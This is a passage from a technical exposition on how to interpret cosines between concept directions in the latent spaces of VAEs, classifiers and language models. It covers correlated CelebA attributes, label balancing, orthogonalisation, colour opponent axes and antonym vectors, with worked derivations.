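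$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(Z_a^\top Z_b)}{\|Z_a\| \, \|Z_b\|}$$

For two models, Procrustes alignment maximizes this quantity, so the shuffled baseline mostly measures how well the codes of the 597 faces match after alignment. The exact value also depends on how the researcher fits the direction, since a regression weights the coordinates differently. Harvey and colleagues proved a related result about the best linear predictions from two sets of codes. For one choice of penalty on the weights, the agreement between these predictions, averaged over random targets, equals centered kernel alignment, a standard measure of the overall similarity between the two sets.

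The alignment itself may produce some of the match, because a rotation in 128 dimensions has 8,128 adjustable parameters. Even if the codes were pure noise that filled all 128 dimensions equally, rotating one set of 597 codes onto another would bring the expression above to nearly 0.4. The value would be lower if the codes had fewer effective dimensions. López and Triesch computed the cosines from the same faces they used for the alignment, so this effect could raise both the real and the shuffled values.

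*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) guards against both problems in a study of linear probes on language models. It shuffles the labels to find the alignment expected by chance and splits the data in half to check that the effect also appears in examples not used for fitting.

López and Triesch's second analysis has a similar safeguard. They fitted the alignment and the direction on some of the faces, transferred the direction to another model, and used it to predict the ratings of the remaining faces. They repeated this with different splits of the data, and the table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual ratings.

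| Where the direction came from | Correlation with held-out ratings |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.534 |
| Another model trained on the same dataset | 0.529 |
| A model trained on a different dataset | 0.516 |

Transferring a direction to another model therefore barely reduces accuracy, and overfitting the alignment cannot explain this. This result is stronger evidence for a shared direction than the cosine of 0.833, which is only 0.20 above the shuffled baseline. Still, the direction accounts for less than 30% of the variation in the ratings, even within a single model.

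Neither analysis shows that attractiveness is encoded differently from other visible properties. If the codes of two models match well, a direction for any visible property that one model encodes should carry over to the other. Comparing attractiveness with other real properties, such as face width, would show whether its cosine is unusually high. Facial measurements alone, such as the distance between the eyes, predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.509, nearly as well as the latent direction did. The direction may therefore be largely a combination of facial proportions that raters like. López and Triesch caution that all their results are correlational, so the results do not establish that moving a code along the direction would make people find the decoded face more attractive.

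## How much of an angle comes from correlated attributes in the data?

Hou and colleagues found that the vectors for "attractive" and makeup point in similar directions. This can happen just because two labels often occur together in the photographs, even if the model stores the two attributes completely separately. The size of this effect can be calculated exactly in a small example.

### Two attributes on perpendicular axes

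Let attributes $a$ and $b$ each take the values 1 and −1 equally often, with correlation $\rho$. They match in a fraction $(1+\rho)/2$ of the images. The model stores each attribute on its own axis, so the code is $z = (a, b)$ plus noise independent of both.

Among images with $a = 1$, the average of $b$ is $\rho$, so the average code is $(1, \rho)$. Among images with $a = -1$ it is $(-1, -\rho)$. The mean-difference vectors for the two attributes are therefore

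$$v_a = (2, 2\rho), \qquad v_b = (2\rho, 2)$$

and their cosine is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{8\rho}{4 + 4\rho^2} = \frac{2\rho}{1+\rho^2}$$

If $\rho = 0.5$, the attributes agree in 75% of images and the cosine between their vectors is 0.80, an angle of about 37 degrees. The axes that store the attributes are at 90 degrees, but each vector is tilted 26.6 degrees from its own axis towards the other, because the average code of images with one attribute is also shifted along the other attribute's axis. If $\rho = -0.5$, the cosine is −0.80 and the attributes look like near opposites.

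A linear probe does not remove the effect unless the codes are free of noise. With noise of variance $s$ in each coordinate, linear regression gives weights for $a$ and $b$ proportional to

$$w_a = (1 + s - \rho^2,\; \rho s), \qquad w_b = (\rho s,\; 1 + s - \rho^2)$$

Without noise, the first coordinate gives $a$ exactly, the second coordinate gets no weight, and the cosine is 0. With noise, the second coordinate helps predict $a$ because $b$ tends to have the same value. At $s = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the weights are (1.75, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.75), and their cosine is 0.53. As the noise grows, the cosine approaches that of the mean-difference vectors.

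| Correlation | Images in which the attributes agree | Cosine of mean-difference vectors | Angle | Cosine of regression weights, noise variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.20 | 79° | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.47 | 62° | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.80 | 37° | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.98 | 13° | 0.87 |

For weak correlations, the cosine of the angle between the mean-difference vectors is about twice the correlation. Even a modest correlation of 0.25 produces a cosine of about 0.5, far larger than expected by chance in a latent space with 100 active dimensions.

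### Smiles, men and open mouths

Larsen and colleagues warned that mean-difference vectors would have problems with highly correlated attributes such as heavy makeup and lipstick.

White noticed this effect while running an online service that automatically added or removed smiles in photographs. Removing a smile also made the face more masculine. The cause was the mix of photographs in CelebA, where 17% of the images show a smiling man, 25% an unsmiling man, 31% a smiling woman and 27% an unsmiling woman. About 40% of the men smile, compared with 53% of the women. (White's text gives these rates as 42% and 58%, which are actually the shares of men and women in the dataset.) The average smiling face is therefore slightly more feminine than the average unsmiling one, so subtracting the smile vector also subtracts that difference.

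The correlation between the two labels is only −0.13, so it may seem surprising that the bias was visible. A likely reason is that the attributes differ in how far they move the code. The general form of the mean-difference vector for attribute $a$ is

$$v_a = e_a + \delta\, e_b$$

where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the shifts in the code that each attribute causes by itself, and $\delta$ is the difference in how common $b$ is between images with $a$ and images without it. For smiling and "male", $\delta = 17/48 - 25/52 \approx -0.13$. If the two shifts are perpendicular and equally long, this turns the smile vector by 7 degrees. If the shift for "male" is three times as long, it turns the smile vector by 21 degrees, while smiling turns the vector for "male" by only 2.5 degrees. The cosine between the two vectors is then −0.40. An attribute with a large effect on the code can thus contaminate the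 vector of a subtler one even if their labels are only weakly correlated.

Smiling and an open mouth are much more strongly related. In White's counts, 36% of the images have both, 12% have only the smile, 12% only the open mouth, and 40% neither. The correlation is 0.52, almost the same as in the example above. Even if the model stored the two attributes on perpendicular axes with equal effects, their mean-difference vectors would have a cosine of 0.82. The label counts alone would account for that value, so it would not show that the model had learned how smiling and opening the mouth are related.

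### Balancing the labels

To correct for this, White repeated images from the rarer combinations until the labels were balanced, then subtracted the averages as before. In the example with $\rho = 0.5$, each image in which $a$ and $b$ disagree appears three times. Half the images with $a = 1$ then have $b = 1$, as do half the images with $a = -1$, so $b$ cancels. The vectors become (2, 0) and (0, 2), with a cosine of 0.

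For smiles, balancing by gender is equivalent to subtracting the average unsmiling man from the average smiling man, doing the same for women, and averaging the two differences. This removed the gender bias from White's edits. White also balanced smiles against open mouths and got two vectors that White could apply separately and to different degrees, even though smiles and open mouths are correlated because of how people smile, not because of how someone chose the photographs.

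However, balancing requires images of every combination of attributes. Repeating the same few photographs of women with moustaches adds no information about such faces, and their other peculiarities end up in the average. The number of combinations also doubles with each added attribute. CelebA's 40 attributes have about a trillion combinations, far more than the dataset has images, so researchers can balance only a few attributes at a time.

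Regression handles more attributes. *ConceptBasis* (2026), a method for finding concept directions, fits all the labels jointly, because an axis for airplanes based on the average of example images also captures sky. With two attributes, the regression model is

$$z = c + a\, e_a + b\, e_b + \text{noise}$$

This regression predicts the code from the labels, unlike a linear probe. In the two-attribute example, it recovers (1, 0) and (0, 1) for any correlation short of ±1 and any amount of noise, given enough images. It assumes that the effects add up, so that a smile shifts the code by the same amount in men and women. Its estimates also become less precise as the correlation rises. The variance of each estimated vector is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times what it would be with uncorrelated labels, which is 1.3 times at a correlation of 0.5 and about 10 times at 0.95.

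Neither method can correct for an unlabelled attribute. For example, White could not balance the "blurry" label against brightness because CelebA has no label for brightness.

### When the model stores the attributes together

The calculations so far assume that the VAE stores the attributes on perpendicular axes and that the correlation enters only when someone averages the codes. But the VAE was trained on the same correlated images, which can change how it stores the attributes.

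In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2020), Träuble, Creager and colleagues proved that if the true factors are correlated and the prior's coordinates are independent, then, under some smoothness conditions, a model can match the data distribution perfectly only if its code is entangled. A model with one coordinate per factor would draw the factors independently and generate rare combinations too often. In the two-attribute example, $a$ and $b$ would disagree in 50% of the generated images instead of 25%.

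One study tested the effect of correlated attributes by training 2,880 VAEs of six types on artificial images in which one pair of factors was correlated to a controlled degree. In one dataset, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles. When the correlation was strong, the models typically used two coordinates for the pair, one that changed size and angle together, following the correlation, and another that changed them in opposite directions. A score of how hard the two factors were to separate, averaged over models, was 0.38 under the strongest correlation, 0.26 and 0.13 under weaker ones, and 0.08 with none. For the uncorrelated pairs, it stayed at about 0.09. The effect was much smaller on dSprites, where the score for orientation and horizontal position fell from 0.17 to 0.11.

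This changes the expected angles. With $\rho = 0.5$, the sum $a + b$ has a variance of 3 and the difference $a - b$ has a variance of 1. A code that gives both of these a variance of 1, as the prior requires, is

$$z = \left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt 3},\; a - b\right)$$

if the noise is ignored. Raising $a$ alone moves the code along (0.58, 1), and raising $b$ alone moves it along (0.58, −1). The cosine between these directions is −0.5, an angle of 120 degrees. The mean-difference vectors are proportional to (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), with a cosine of 0.5 and an angle of 60 degrees.

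| How the model stores two attributes with a correlation of 0.5 | Cosine on the original data | Cosine on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| On perpendicular axes | 0.80 | 0 |
| In a code whose covariance matches the prior | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The values in the second row are $\rho$ and $-\rho$ for any correlation, and rotating the latent space does not change them. Balancing therefore does not always produce a right angle. It removes the correlation among the images being averaged, but the angle still depends on how the model stores the attributes. An obtuse angle after balancing may mean only that a combination of the two attributes was rare in training, so the model placed it far from the centre of the prior. Here the code for $a = 1$ and $b = -1$ is 2 from the origin, and the code for $a = b = 1$ is 1.15 from it. Real VAEs probably fall between the two rows, since their codes match the prior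 only roughly.

Träuble and colleagues found that their models entangled the factors but still encoded both. They gave one model images of large objects at small viewing angles, a combination absent from its training data. The model reconstructed these images, and their codes extended the grid formed by the codes of the training images. Both factors therefore had roughly straight directions, at an angle to the latent axes. Across 180 models, a linear regression fitted to 100 labelled images and applied to the two entangled coordinates reduced the separation score from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 labels reduced it only to 0.15. The regression failed when the pair of factors was spread over more than two coordinates, or when a factor such as colour had no natural order.

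### Making the vectors perpendicular afterwards

Another common correction leaves the data alone and changes the vectors. Projection removes from one vector the part that lies along the other:

$$v_a' = v_a - \frac{v_a \cdot v_b}{v_b \cdot v_b}\, v_b$$

The result is perpendicular to $v_b$. Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation applies the same step to a list of vectors, making each one perpendicular to all those before it.

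In the first example, with $\rho = 0.5$, the vectors are $v_a$ = (2, 1) and $v_b$ = (1, 2), and the true axes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Keeping $v_b$ fixed gives

$$v_a' = (2, 1) - \tfrac{4}{5}(1, 2) = (1.2, -0.6)$$

The old vector $v_a$ was 26.6 degrees from the true axis, on the side towards $b$, and the new vector $v_a'$ is 26.6 degrees from it on the other side. An edit along $v_a$ raised $b$ by half as much as it raised $a$, while an edit along $v_a'$ lowers $b$ by half as much as it raises $a$. The vector $v_b$ still has its original error. Keeping $v_a$ fixed at (2, 1) instead turns $v_b$ into (−0.6, 1.2). Either order gives two directions at a right angle, but the two pairs differ and neither pair matches the true axes.

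Turning both vectors apart by the same amount would recover the true axes here, but only because each had contaminated the other equally. If "male" shifts the code three times as far as smiling does, it is better to keep the "male" vector fixed, which leaves the corrected smile vector only 2.5 degrees off. Keeping the smile vector fixed would leave the "male" vector 21 degrees off, and turning both equally would leave each about 9 degrees off. Which vector to keep fixed thus depends on how much each is contaminated, and this cannot be determined from the angle between them. The problem grows with the number of attributes, because making one vector perpendicular to another changes its angle to every vector not yet processed.

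Projection also shortens the vector, to $\sqrt{1 - \cos^2\theta}$ of its original length. The vector keeps 80% of its length at a cosine of 0.6, 44% at 0.9, and 31% at 0.95. The sampling error does not shrink in the same proportion, so for two labels as close as heavy makeup and lipstick, much of what remains may be noise.

Making one attribute's vector perpendicular to another's may also remove part of the attribute itself. Smiling raises the cheeks, and CelebA has a label for high cheekbones. Making the smile vector perpendicular to the cheekbone vector may therefore produce an edit that widens the mouth but leaves the cheeks flat. Someone who wants to control only the mouth may prefer this edit, but the new vector is not a better estimate than the original of what the model encodes as a smile.

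Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, avoid choosing an order by adjusting all the vectors at once. They worked with image classifiers, computing for each CelebA attribute a vector that is equivalent to the mean difference. They then minimized

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} + \alpha \sum_{i,j} \left(\cos\theta_{ij} - I_{ij}\right)^2$$

The first term keeps each vector close to its attribute's effect on the network's activations. The second penalizes every cosine between different vectors, since $I_{ij}$ is 1 for a vector paired with itself and 0 otherwise. Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty, not the size of an edit.

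With moderate values of $\alpha$, the vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular and on average separated images with and without the attribute slightly better than before. With very large values, separation collapsed, because even random perpendicular vectors satisfy the penalty. The effect also varied by attribute. When Erogullari and colleagues started from the original vectors and made them perpendicular, the vector for "pale skin" improved the most at separating images and the one for "young" deteriorated the most. Youth is visible partly through traits that have their own labels, such as gray hair, so the penalty may have removed some real information about youth from its vector.

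The best evidence that such a correction can help comes from an experiment in which Erogullari and colleagues set the correlations themselves. They printed a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, then added a white box to half the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. A network trained on these images to recognise blond hair learned to use the timestamp as a shortcut. Removing the original timestamp direction from its activations helped only slightly on images with a timestamp and clearly reduced accuracy on clean images, probably because the direction also encoded blond hair. Removing the orthogonalised direction instead gave good accuracy on both.

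They also tested edits with a diffusion autoencoder, a diffusion model with an encoder, and judged the images by eye. In their examples, adding the original necktie vector to a face also added moustaches and eyeglasses, while the corrected vector added the necktie with much less change to the rest of the face. These results are consistent with contamination from correlated labels, since most people who wear neckties in CelebA are men, but there were too few images to tell how often the correction works.

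### Reading the angle as a description of the photographs

The usual reading of angles is defensible if the relation between two concepts means how often they occur together in the training images. In a code whose covariance matches the prior, the cosine of the mean-difference vectors equals the correlation between the labels, as in the second row of the table above. Shen and colleagues compared cosines with correlations between attribute scores in generated faces, and their results fit this reading for GANs. Erogullari and colleagues show the label correlations in CelebA next to the cosines of the original vectors, and the same groups of attributes appear in both. For example, high cheekbones, smiling and a slightly open mouth have similar vectors, while moustaches and makeup have opposing ones.

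An unexpected negative cosine between "smiling" and "male" would have alerted White to the imbalance in CelebA before users of the smile service saw it. But nothing about faces requires men to smile less, and a dataset of family snapshots might give a different angle. Anyone with the labels can also count how often they occur together without training a model. The angle adds information about the model only where it differs from what those counts predict. That prediction depends on how the model stores the attributes, so a correlation of 0.5 gave a cosine of 0.80 in one case and 0.50 in the other.

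To measure how much the counts contribute, a researcher can keep the trained encoder fixed and change the mix of images used to compute the directions. Suppose three samples from the same dataset have correlations of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 between two labels. If the model stores the attributes on perpendicular axes, the cosines of the mean-difference vectors in these samples are 0.80, 0 and −0.80. In the code that matches the prior, they are 0.50, −0.50 and −0.93. For each code, the changes across samples come entirely from the choice of images.

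The cosine in the balanced sample is the one to interpret as a property of the model, though with some care. If it stays clearly positive, the two attributes may move the code in partly the same way, as smiling and high cheekbones probably do. An unlabelled property that accompanies both attributes, such as brightness, would also make the cosine positive. Pairs of images that differ in only one respect, as with White's blurred copies and Erogullari and colleagues' timestamps, rule out this second explanation, but they are hard to obtain for a smile or a beard.

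The directions for two attributes may be at an oblique angle because the attributes change the same pixels or because they were correlated during training, and even a balanced cosine does not distinguish these causes. Telling these causes apart requires training new models on datasets that differ only in that correlation, as Träuble and colleagues did. In their artificial scenes, object size and viewing angle were no harder to separate than other pairs when the correlation was absent, so the correlation caused the entanglement. The equivalent experiment with faces would be to retrain a VAE on subsets of CelebA with different proportions of, say, smiling men, and compare the balanced cosines across the models.

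## When do opposite directions stand for opposite concepts?

Smiling and frowning are the two ends of a scale with a neutral expression in the middle. If a VAE encodes this scale along a straight line, the directions from a neutral face to a smile and to a frown have a cosine of −1. But obtuse angles also appear when one label is the negation of another, when categories exclude each other, and when attributes rarely occur together. Colour is the best-documented case of a real two-ended scale in the latent space of autoencoders, though part of the opposition reported for colour comes from how researchers measured it.

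### Negation

The mean-difference vector for "smiling" is $v = m_1 - m_0$. For "not smiling", the two groups of images swap places, so the vector is $m_0 - m_1 = -v$. The cosine between them is exactly −1, even if the encoder is untrained or the labels are random. Linear and logistic regression probes also give opposite vectors, because swapping the labels 0 and 1 reverses the sign of every weight. We would therefore learn nothing about the model by comparing the vector for CelebA's "no beard" label with one for "beard".

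The vector $-v$ also stands for something less specific than the opposite of a smile. The group without a smile contains neutral, sad and surprised faces, so $-v$ leads from the average smiling face to the average of all these expressions. Subtracting $v$ from the code of a smiling face should therefore remove the smile. Subtracting it from the code of a neutral face moves the code beyond the average of the non-smiling group, and one has to decode the result to see whether it is a frown.

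### Exclusive categories

Suppose that $K$ categories are equally common, each image belongs to exactly one, and the average codes $m_1, \dots, m_K$ are orthogonal and have the same length $r$. The vector for category $i$ is its average minus the average of all other images. With $\bar m$ for the average of all the images, this is

$$v_i = m_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} m_j = \frac{K}{K-1}\,(m_i - \bar m)$$

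These vectors add up to zero. Because the averages are orthogonal and equally long, the vectors also have the same length, and every pair is at the same angle. The earlier formula for the average cosine of vectors that add up to zero therefore holds for each pair:

$$\cos\theta = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

With two categories the cosine is −1, which is negation again, and with three it is −0.5, an angle of 120 degrees. The cosine also equals the correlation between the labels of two of the categories, so in this case the angle gives no information beyond the label counts.

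If blond, brown and black hair have average codes at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the vector for blond is (1, −0.5, −0.5) and the vector for brown is (−0.5, 1, −0.5). These vectors are 120 degrees apart, although neither colour is the opposite of the other. Subtracting the blond vector from the average blond code gives (0, 0.5, 0.5), halfway between the averages for brown and black. Adding it to the average brown code gives (1, 0.5, −0.5), which is not the average for blond. To turn brown hair blond, the edit should add the average blond code minus the average brown code, (1, −1, 0).

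Unequal category sizes alone can make two categories look like opposites. Suppose 60% of the people in a dataset have black hair, 30% have brown and 10% have blond, with the same average codes as before. The cosine is then −0.93 for black and brown, −0.42 for black and blond, and 0.06 for brown and blond. The black and brown vectors are nearly negations of each other because most people without black hair have brown hair, and most people without brown hair have black hair. Brown and blond look unrelated because both vectors mainly point away from black.

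Image classifiers arrive at the equal-angle arrangement through training. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 classifiers on seven datasets and continued after the networks had practically stopped making errors on the training images. In the last layer, the class averages, measured from the overall average, approached equal lengths and a cosine of −1/(C − 1) for every pair, where C is the number of classes. This is the widest angle that C vectors can all have with one another. CIFAR-10, one of the datasets, has ten classes, so in the limit the vector for cats is 96 degrees from both the vector for dogs and the vector for trucks. These angles show that the classifier separates the classes, but not which classes are alike. A VAE's loss doesn't include class labels, so training doesn't push it toward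 this arrangement in the same way, but the calculation above applies whenever its average codes are roughly orthogonal.

### Recognising a two-ended scale

Attributes that seldom occur together, such as "male" and "wearing lipstick" in CelebA, can also have vectors at an obtuse angle, even if the model stores them separately. Balancing the labels reveals that they are separate, and this is possible because some photographs show men wearing lipstick. Mutually exclusive categories can't be balanced this way because no image shows both.

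A better test for a scale uses images from both ends and the middle. For smiling, neutral and frowning faces, a researcher would compute the vectors from the neutral average to the smiling average and to the frowning average. The cosine between these vectors is −1 if the three averages lie on a line with the neutral one between the others. It is 0.5 if the averages are equally far apart, like exclusive categories, as in the earlier example with digits. Sampling error also pushes the cosine towards 0.5, because both vectors contain the same error in the neutral average, so it would not explain a strongly negative cosine. CelebA has no label for frowning, but the Toronto Faces Dataset would allow the test.

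The decoded images have to confirm the result, and small edits are not enough. For a small step $\alpha$, the decoder $g$ is nearly linear, so

$$g(z - \alpha v) - g(z) \approx -\left[\,g(z + \alpha v) - g(z)\,\right]$$

Reversing an edit thus reverses the change in every pixel, whatever the direction means. If an edit adds dark spectacle frames, the reversed edit brightens the same pixels. This produces a face with bright rings around the eyes, which is not the opposite of a face with glasses. When a direction does stand for two opposite concepts, both ends are recognisable over a wide range of steps and the middle looks neutral. The eighth component in Lu and colleagues' face model comes close. It runs from a smile to a sad expression, although it also changed how masculine the face looked.

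### Colour in the autoencoders of text-to-image models

Colours have a natural neutral point, grey. Vision scientists describe colour with one brightness axis and two opponent axes, red–green and blue–yellow. Santamaria and colleagues expected to find these axes in autoencoders, because decorrelating the responses of the eye's colour receptors to natural scenes produces the same three axes. They examined the VAEs of five text-to-image models: SD1.5 and SDXL (4 latent channels each), SD3 and FLUX (16 each), and FLUX.2 (32).

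Their first experiment added a constant to one channel at every position, as described earlier. This moved the image's colour in a consistent direction in all five models. But most channels changed a mixture of colours, and several could have similar effects, such as turning the image green.

To measure how much large offsets damage edges and textures, they compared each edited image with the unedited reconstruction. They used CIEDE2000, a standard measure of perceived colour difference, and a structural similarity score that ignores overall brightness, computed on greyscale versions of the images. As the offset grew, the colour difference rose steadily, while the structural similarity stayed close to 1 and then fell.

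They also trained small autoencoders from scratch on 64 × 64 photographs, with and without a KL term. In the models with only three channels, each channel closely matched one of the expected axes, with one controlling brightness and the other two controlling the opponent colours. In models with more channels, colour was spread over several of them.

The second step was to find out which image patterns affect the code most. Santamaria and colleagues approximated the encoder by a matrix. If the columns of $X$ are images, measured as deviations from flat grey, and the columns of $Z$ are their codes, the least-squares approximation is

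$$M_{\text{enc}} = Z X^{\dagger}$$

where $X^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $X$. The right singular vectors of $M_{\text{enc}}$ are image patterns, ordered by how strongly they drive the code. From a million patches of 16 × 16 pixels, they found colourless patterns and two pairs of opponent colours among the leading vectors of all five models.

The matrix is a rough substitute for the encoder. The test was to pass its codes through the real decoder and compare the output with the full model's, using a score that is 1 for perfect agreement. The score averaged only 0.40 on the small patches, and for SD3 it was −0.03, meaning the error was as large as the output itself. On images of 64 × 64 pixels the average was 0.66, so these larger images provide more reliable evidence. The colour directions looked similar on them.

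The third step produced directions for editing. Santamaria and colleagues generated seven reference objects of different colours, added offsets to one channel at a time within the object, and measured the resulting colour change in CIELAB. This is a colour space with an axis for lightness ($L^*$), one from green to red ($a^*$) and one from blue to yellow ($b^*$). Dividing each change by the size of the offset gives a row of three slopes:

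$$\left(\frac{\Delta L^*}{\Delta z_c},\; \frac{\Delta a^*}{\Delta z_c},\; \frac{\Delta b^*}{\Delta z_c}\right)$$

The rows for all channels and offsets form a sensitivity matrix. Its singular value decomposition yields three latent directions, which the paper describes as one for brightness and two for opponent colours.

These directions work well for editing. Santamaria and colleagues trained a small network to choose how far to move along each direction to give an object a requested colour. On prompts that specified one of the standard web colours by number, accuracy with FLUX rose from 5.9% to 81.2%. This is evidence that the three directions together control colour, but it doesn't show that each is an opponent axis, because any other three independent directions in the same three-dimensional space would reach the same colours, and the network could learn the steps for those instead.

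### Experiments with uniform colours

Two earlier studies encoded images that each contained one flat colour. In *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models*, Arias, Solà and colleagues (2025) used 300 such images and averaged each image's latent code over all positions, which left four numbers per image. The first three principal components accounted for 54.6%, 31.7% and 13.5% of the variance. The first component correlated with brightness (0.72). The second ran from green to magenta and the third from blue to orange. Hues formed a circle in the plane of the second and third components.

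Arias and colleagues then encoded 80 greyscale images of simple shapes and decoded them from one channel at a time. Channel 4, which carries most of the blue–orange axis, recovered 56% of the structural similarity achieved with all four channels. Channel 1, which carries much of the brightness, recovered 72%, and channel 3, the main channel for green–magenta, recovered almost none. A large edit along the blue–orange axis is therefore likely to disturb shapes, which is consistent with the damage that Santamaria and colleagues measured in real photographs.

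The other study, *The Latent Color Subspace* (Pach, Bader and colleagues, 2026), used 400 flat colours and the VAE of FLUX. Three principal components explained essentially all the variance, and the colours formed a double cone with black and white at the tips. Hue was the angle around the axis, saturation was the distance from it, and mid-grey was near the centre. The VAEs of SD3.5, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image had a similar layout.

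Pach and colleagues tested this geometry by using it to change colours during generation. They fixed the positions of only eight colours (six hues, black and white) and calculated the rest from those. On a benchmark of coloured objects, moving the codes towards the requested colour raised accuracy from 9% to 72% when the prompt didn't name the colour. Naming it gave 79%. The method relies on rotating and shifting colours within the double cone, so its success supports the geometry more directly than the success of a network trained on measured outcomes would. The edits also had to be made at the right stage, because directly shifting the codes late in generation produced colour that looked like a thin layer of paint on the object.

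### Which evidence for opponent colours is independent of the method?

CIELAB already includes the colour opposition that the sensitivity matrix is used to find. Its colour axes run from green to red and from blue to yellow through grey, and any straight line through its grey point connects two opposing colours. The singular vectors of any matrix are orthogonal, and a matrix with three columns has at most three with a non-zero effect. One brightness axis and two opponent axes are therefore close to the only result this step could give, although it could still have mixed brightness with colour or picked out different pairs of colours.

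For the encoder, Santamaria and colleagues used ordinary red, green and blue pixel values instead of CIELAB, and plotted the results in a chart whose axes are not opponent colours. But the singular vectors are again orthogonal, so if the strongest flat pattern is grey, with equal amounts (1, 1, 1) of red, green and blue, the amounts in every other flat pattern must add up to zero. A pattern such as (−1, 2, −1), green against magenta, meets this condition, but a pattern that only adds green does not. Orthogonality therefore makes the remaining flat patterns opponent once brightness has its own vector. The method does not force brightness to separate from colour, nor does it determine the particular colour pairs.

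The experiments with flat colours have a similar limitation, because red and cyan are already exact opposites in pixel space. Relative to mid-grey, red is (0.5, −0.5, −0.5) and cyan is (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5). An encoder that is roughly linear for flat colours would keep their codes opposite without having learned that the two colours are opposites. The result would then show that the encoder preserves the arrangement of colours in pixel space. Running the same analysis on an untrained encoder would show how much training adds.

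Which colours count as opposites also depends on the colour space. In the hue circle that Pach and colleagues used, red is opposite cyan and 120 degrees from green, the same angle as between the directions for three mutually exclusive categories. Vision scientists, however, treat red and green as opponent colours.

The evidence from the small three-channel autoencoders depends on neither CIELAB nor a singular value decomposition, because the axes are the network's own channels and the analysis does not rotate them. The VAE's channels match the opponent axes, as Rolínek and colleagues' result on principal directions predicts. The plain autoencoder's match is more surprising because, as Santamaria and colleagues point out, its objective favours no orientation. One possible cause is the Adam optimizer, which rescales each weight's update separately and so does not treat all rotations of a network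 alike. This evidence is also limited, since it comes from small models and grids of edited images judged by eye.

Colour is also unusually well suited to two-ended scales. Reversing the pixel changes of a colour edit produces another colour edit, so both ends are meaningful. This is not true of eyeglasses or beards, and it is an open question for smiles.

### Antonyms in language models

Words offer many more pairs of opposites to test. Their vectors are often similar, because antonyms share a subject. Suppose the vector for "hot" is $T + t$ and the vector for "cold" is $T - t$, where $T$ stands for temperature in general and $t$, at a right angle to it, for the position on the scale. Their cosine is

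$$\frac{\|T\|^2 - \|t\|^2}{\|T\|^2 + \|t\|^2}$$

which is 0.6 if $T$ is twice as long as $t$. The opposition appears only after subtracting what the two words have in common. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found that cosine similarity was a poor way to tell antonyms from synonyms in the early, middle and final layers of language models. Probes trained for the purpose could recover the relation.

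*Semantic projection* (2018) builds scales from word vectors by subtraction. For size, it subtracts each of "small", "little" and "tiny" from each of "large", "big" and "huge", and averages the nine differences. The differences for one scale were only moderately aligned. The cosine between one difference and the average of the other eight was 0.53 on average, compared with 0.10 when the average came from a different scale. Part of the alignment comes from shared words, since "large" minus "small" and "large" minus "tiny" both contain "large". Six unrelated words with orthogonal vectors of equal length would give a cosine of 0.43. A single straight line is therefore a rough description of the scale, even for words chosen as opposites.

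The most direct test of opposite directions used sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite a language model's internal activations as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, in the hope that each vector stands for one concept. The coefficients cannot be negative, so vectors can be added but not subtracted. *AbsTopK* (2025) points out that such a dictionary therefore needs two opposite vectors to represent a two-ended concept such as positive and negative sentiment. If antonyms lie at the two ends of one line, their vectors should have a cosine near −1.

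The test covered 20 antonym pairs, such as happy and sad, at two layers of Google's Gemma 2 language model. The average cosines between antonyms were close to those for randomly chosen pairs. As a check, the researchers compared the two vectors that a sparse autoencoder has for each concept, one for detecting it and one for writing it back. Among the antonyms, each concept's two vectors had an average cosine of 0.72 at one layer and 0.76 at the other, so the method could detect a relation where one existed.

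A search of the whole dictionary did find pairs of vectors with cosines as low as −0.99, but their descriptions were mostly unrelated, such as sports injuries and celestial bodies for a pair with a cosine of −0.96. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) offers a likely explanation. In dictionaries from the same collection, vectors that are active on a large share of words tend to form opposite pairs, with two entries representing the two halves of one line. The meaning of some of these lines changes with the text. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. A fixed description of either vector would therefore be misleading, even though the line affects what the model writes.

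The researchers who tested the antonyms also added vectors to the model's activations, or subtracted them, while it answered "How are you?" They had another language model judge 20 answers for each edit. Adding the "sad" vector made 8 answers sadder. Subtracting the "happy" vector made 2 sadder and 3 happier, and left the other 15 neutral.

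## Does the angle depend on the choice of latent coordinates?

Researchers compute the cosine between two directions from the latent coordinates that one trained VAE learned. Another VAE may fit the same images equally well with different coordinates, and the cosine may then be different. A quantity is identifiable if any two models of the same class that produce the same distribution of images must give it the same value. Locatello and colleagues proved that the individual coordinates of a VAE are not identifiable without further assumptions. The angles between directions might still be identifiable.

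### Rotating and stretching the latent space

A model's latent coordinates can change without affecting its images if the decoder first undoes the change. If the change is a rotation, every angle stays the same, because rotating two vectors together changes neither their lengths nor their dot product.

Stretching one latent coordinate changes angles between directions. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but multiplying the second coordinate by 10 turns them into (1, 10) and (1, −10), with a cosine of (1 − 100)/101 = −0.98. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 instead gives a cosine of 0.98. The same two edits can therefore look independent, nearly opposite or nearly identical, even though their effects on the image are the same.

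Probe weights change in the opposite way. If a coordinate becomes ten times larger, its weight must become ten times smaller for the probe to give the same score. Stretching the second coordinate by a factor of ten turns the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which have a cosine of 0.98. The same stretch can make two mean-difference vectors point in nearly opposite directions and two probe directions point in nearly the same direction.

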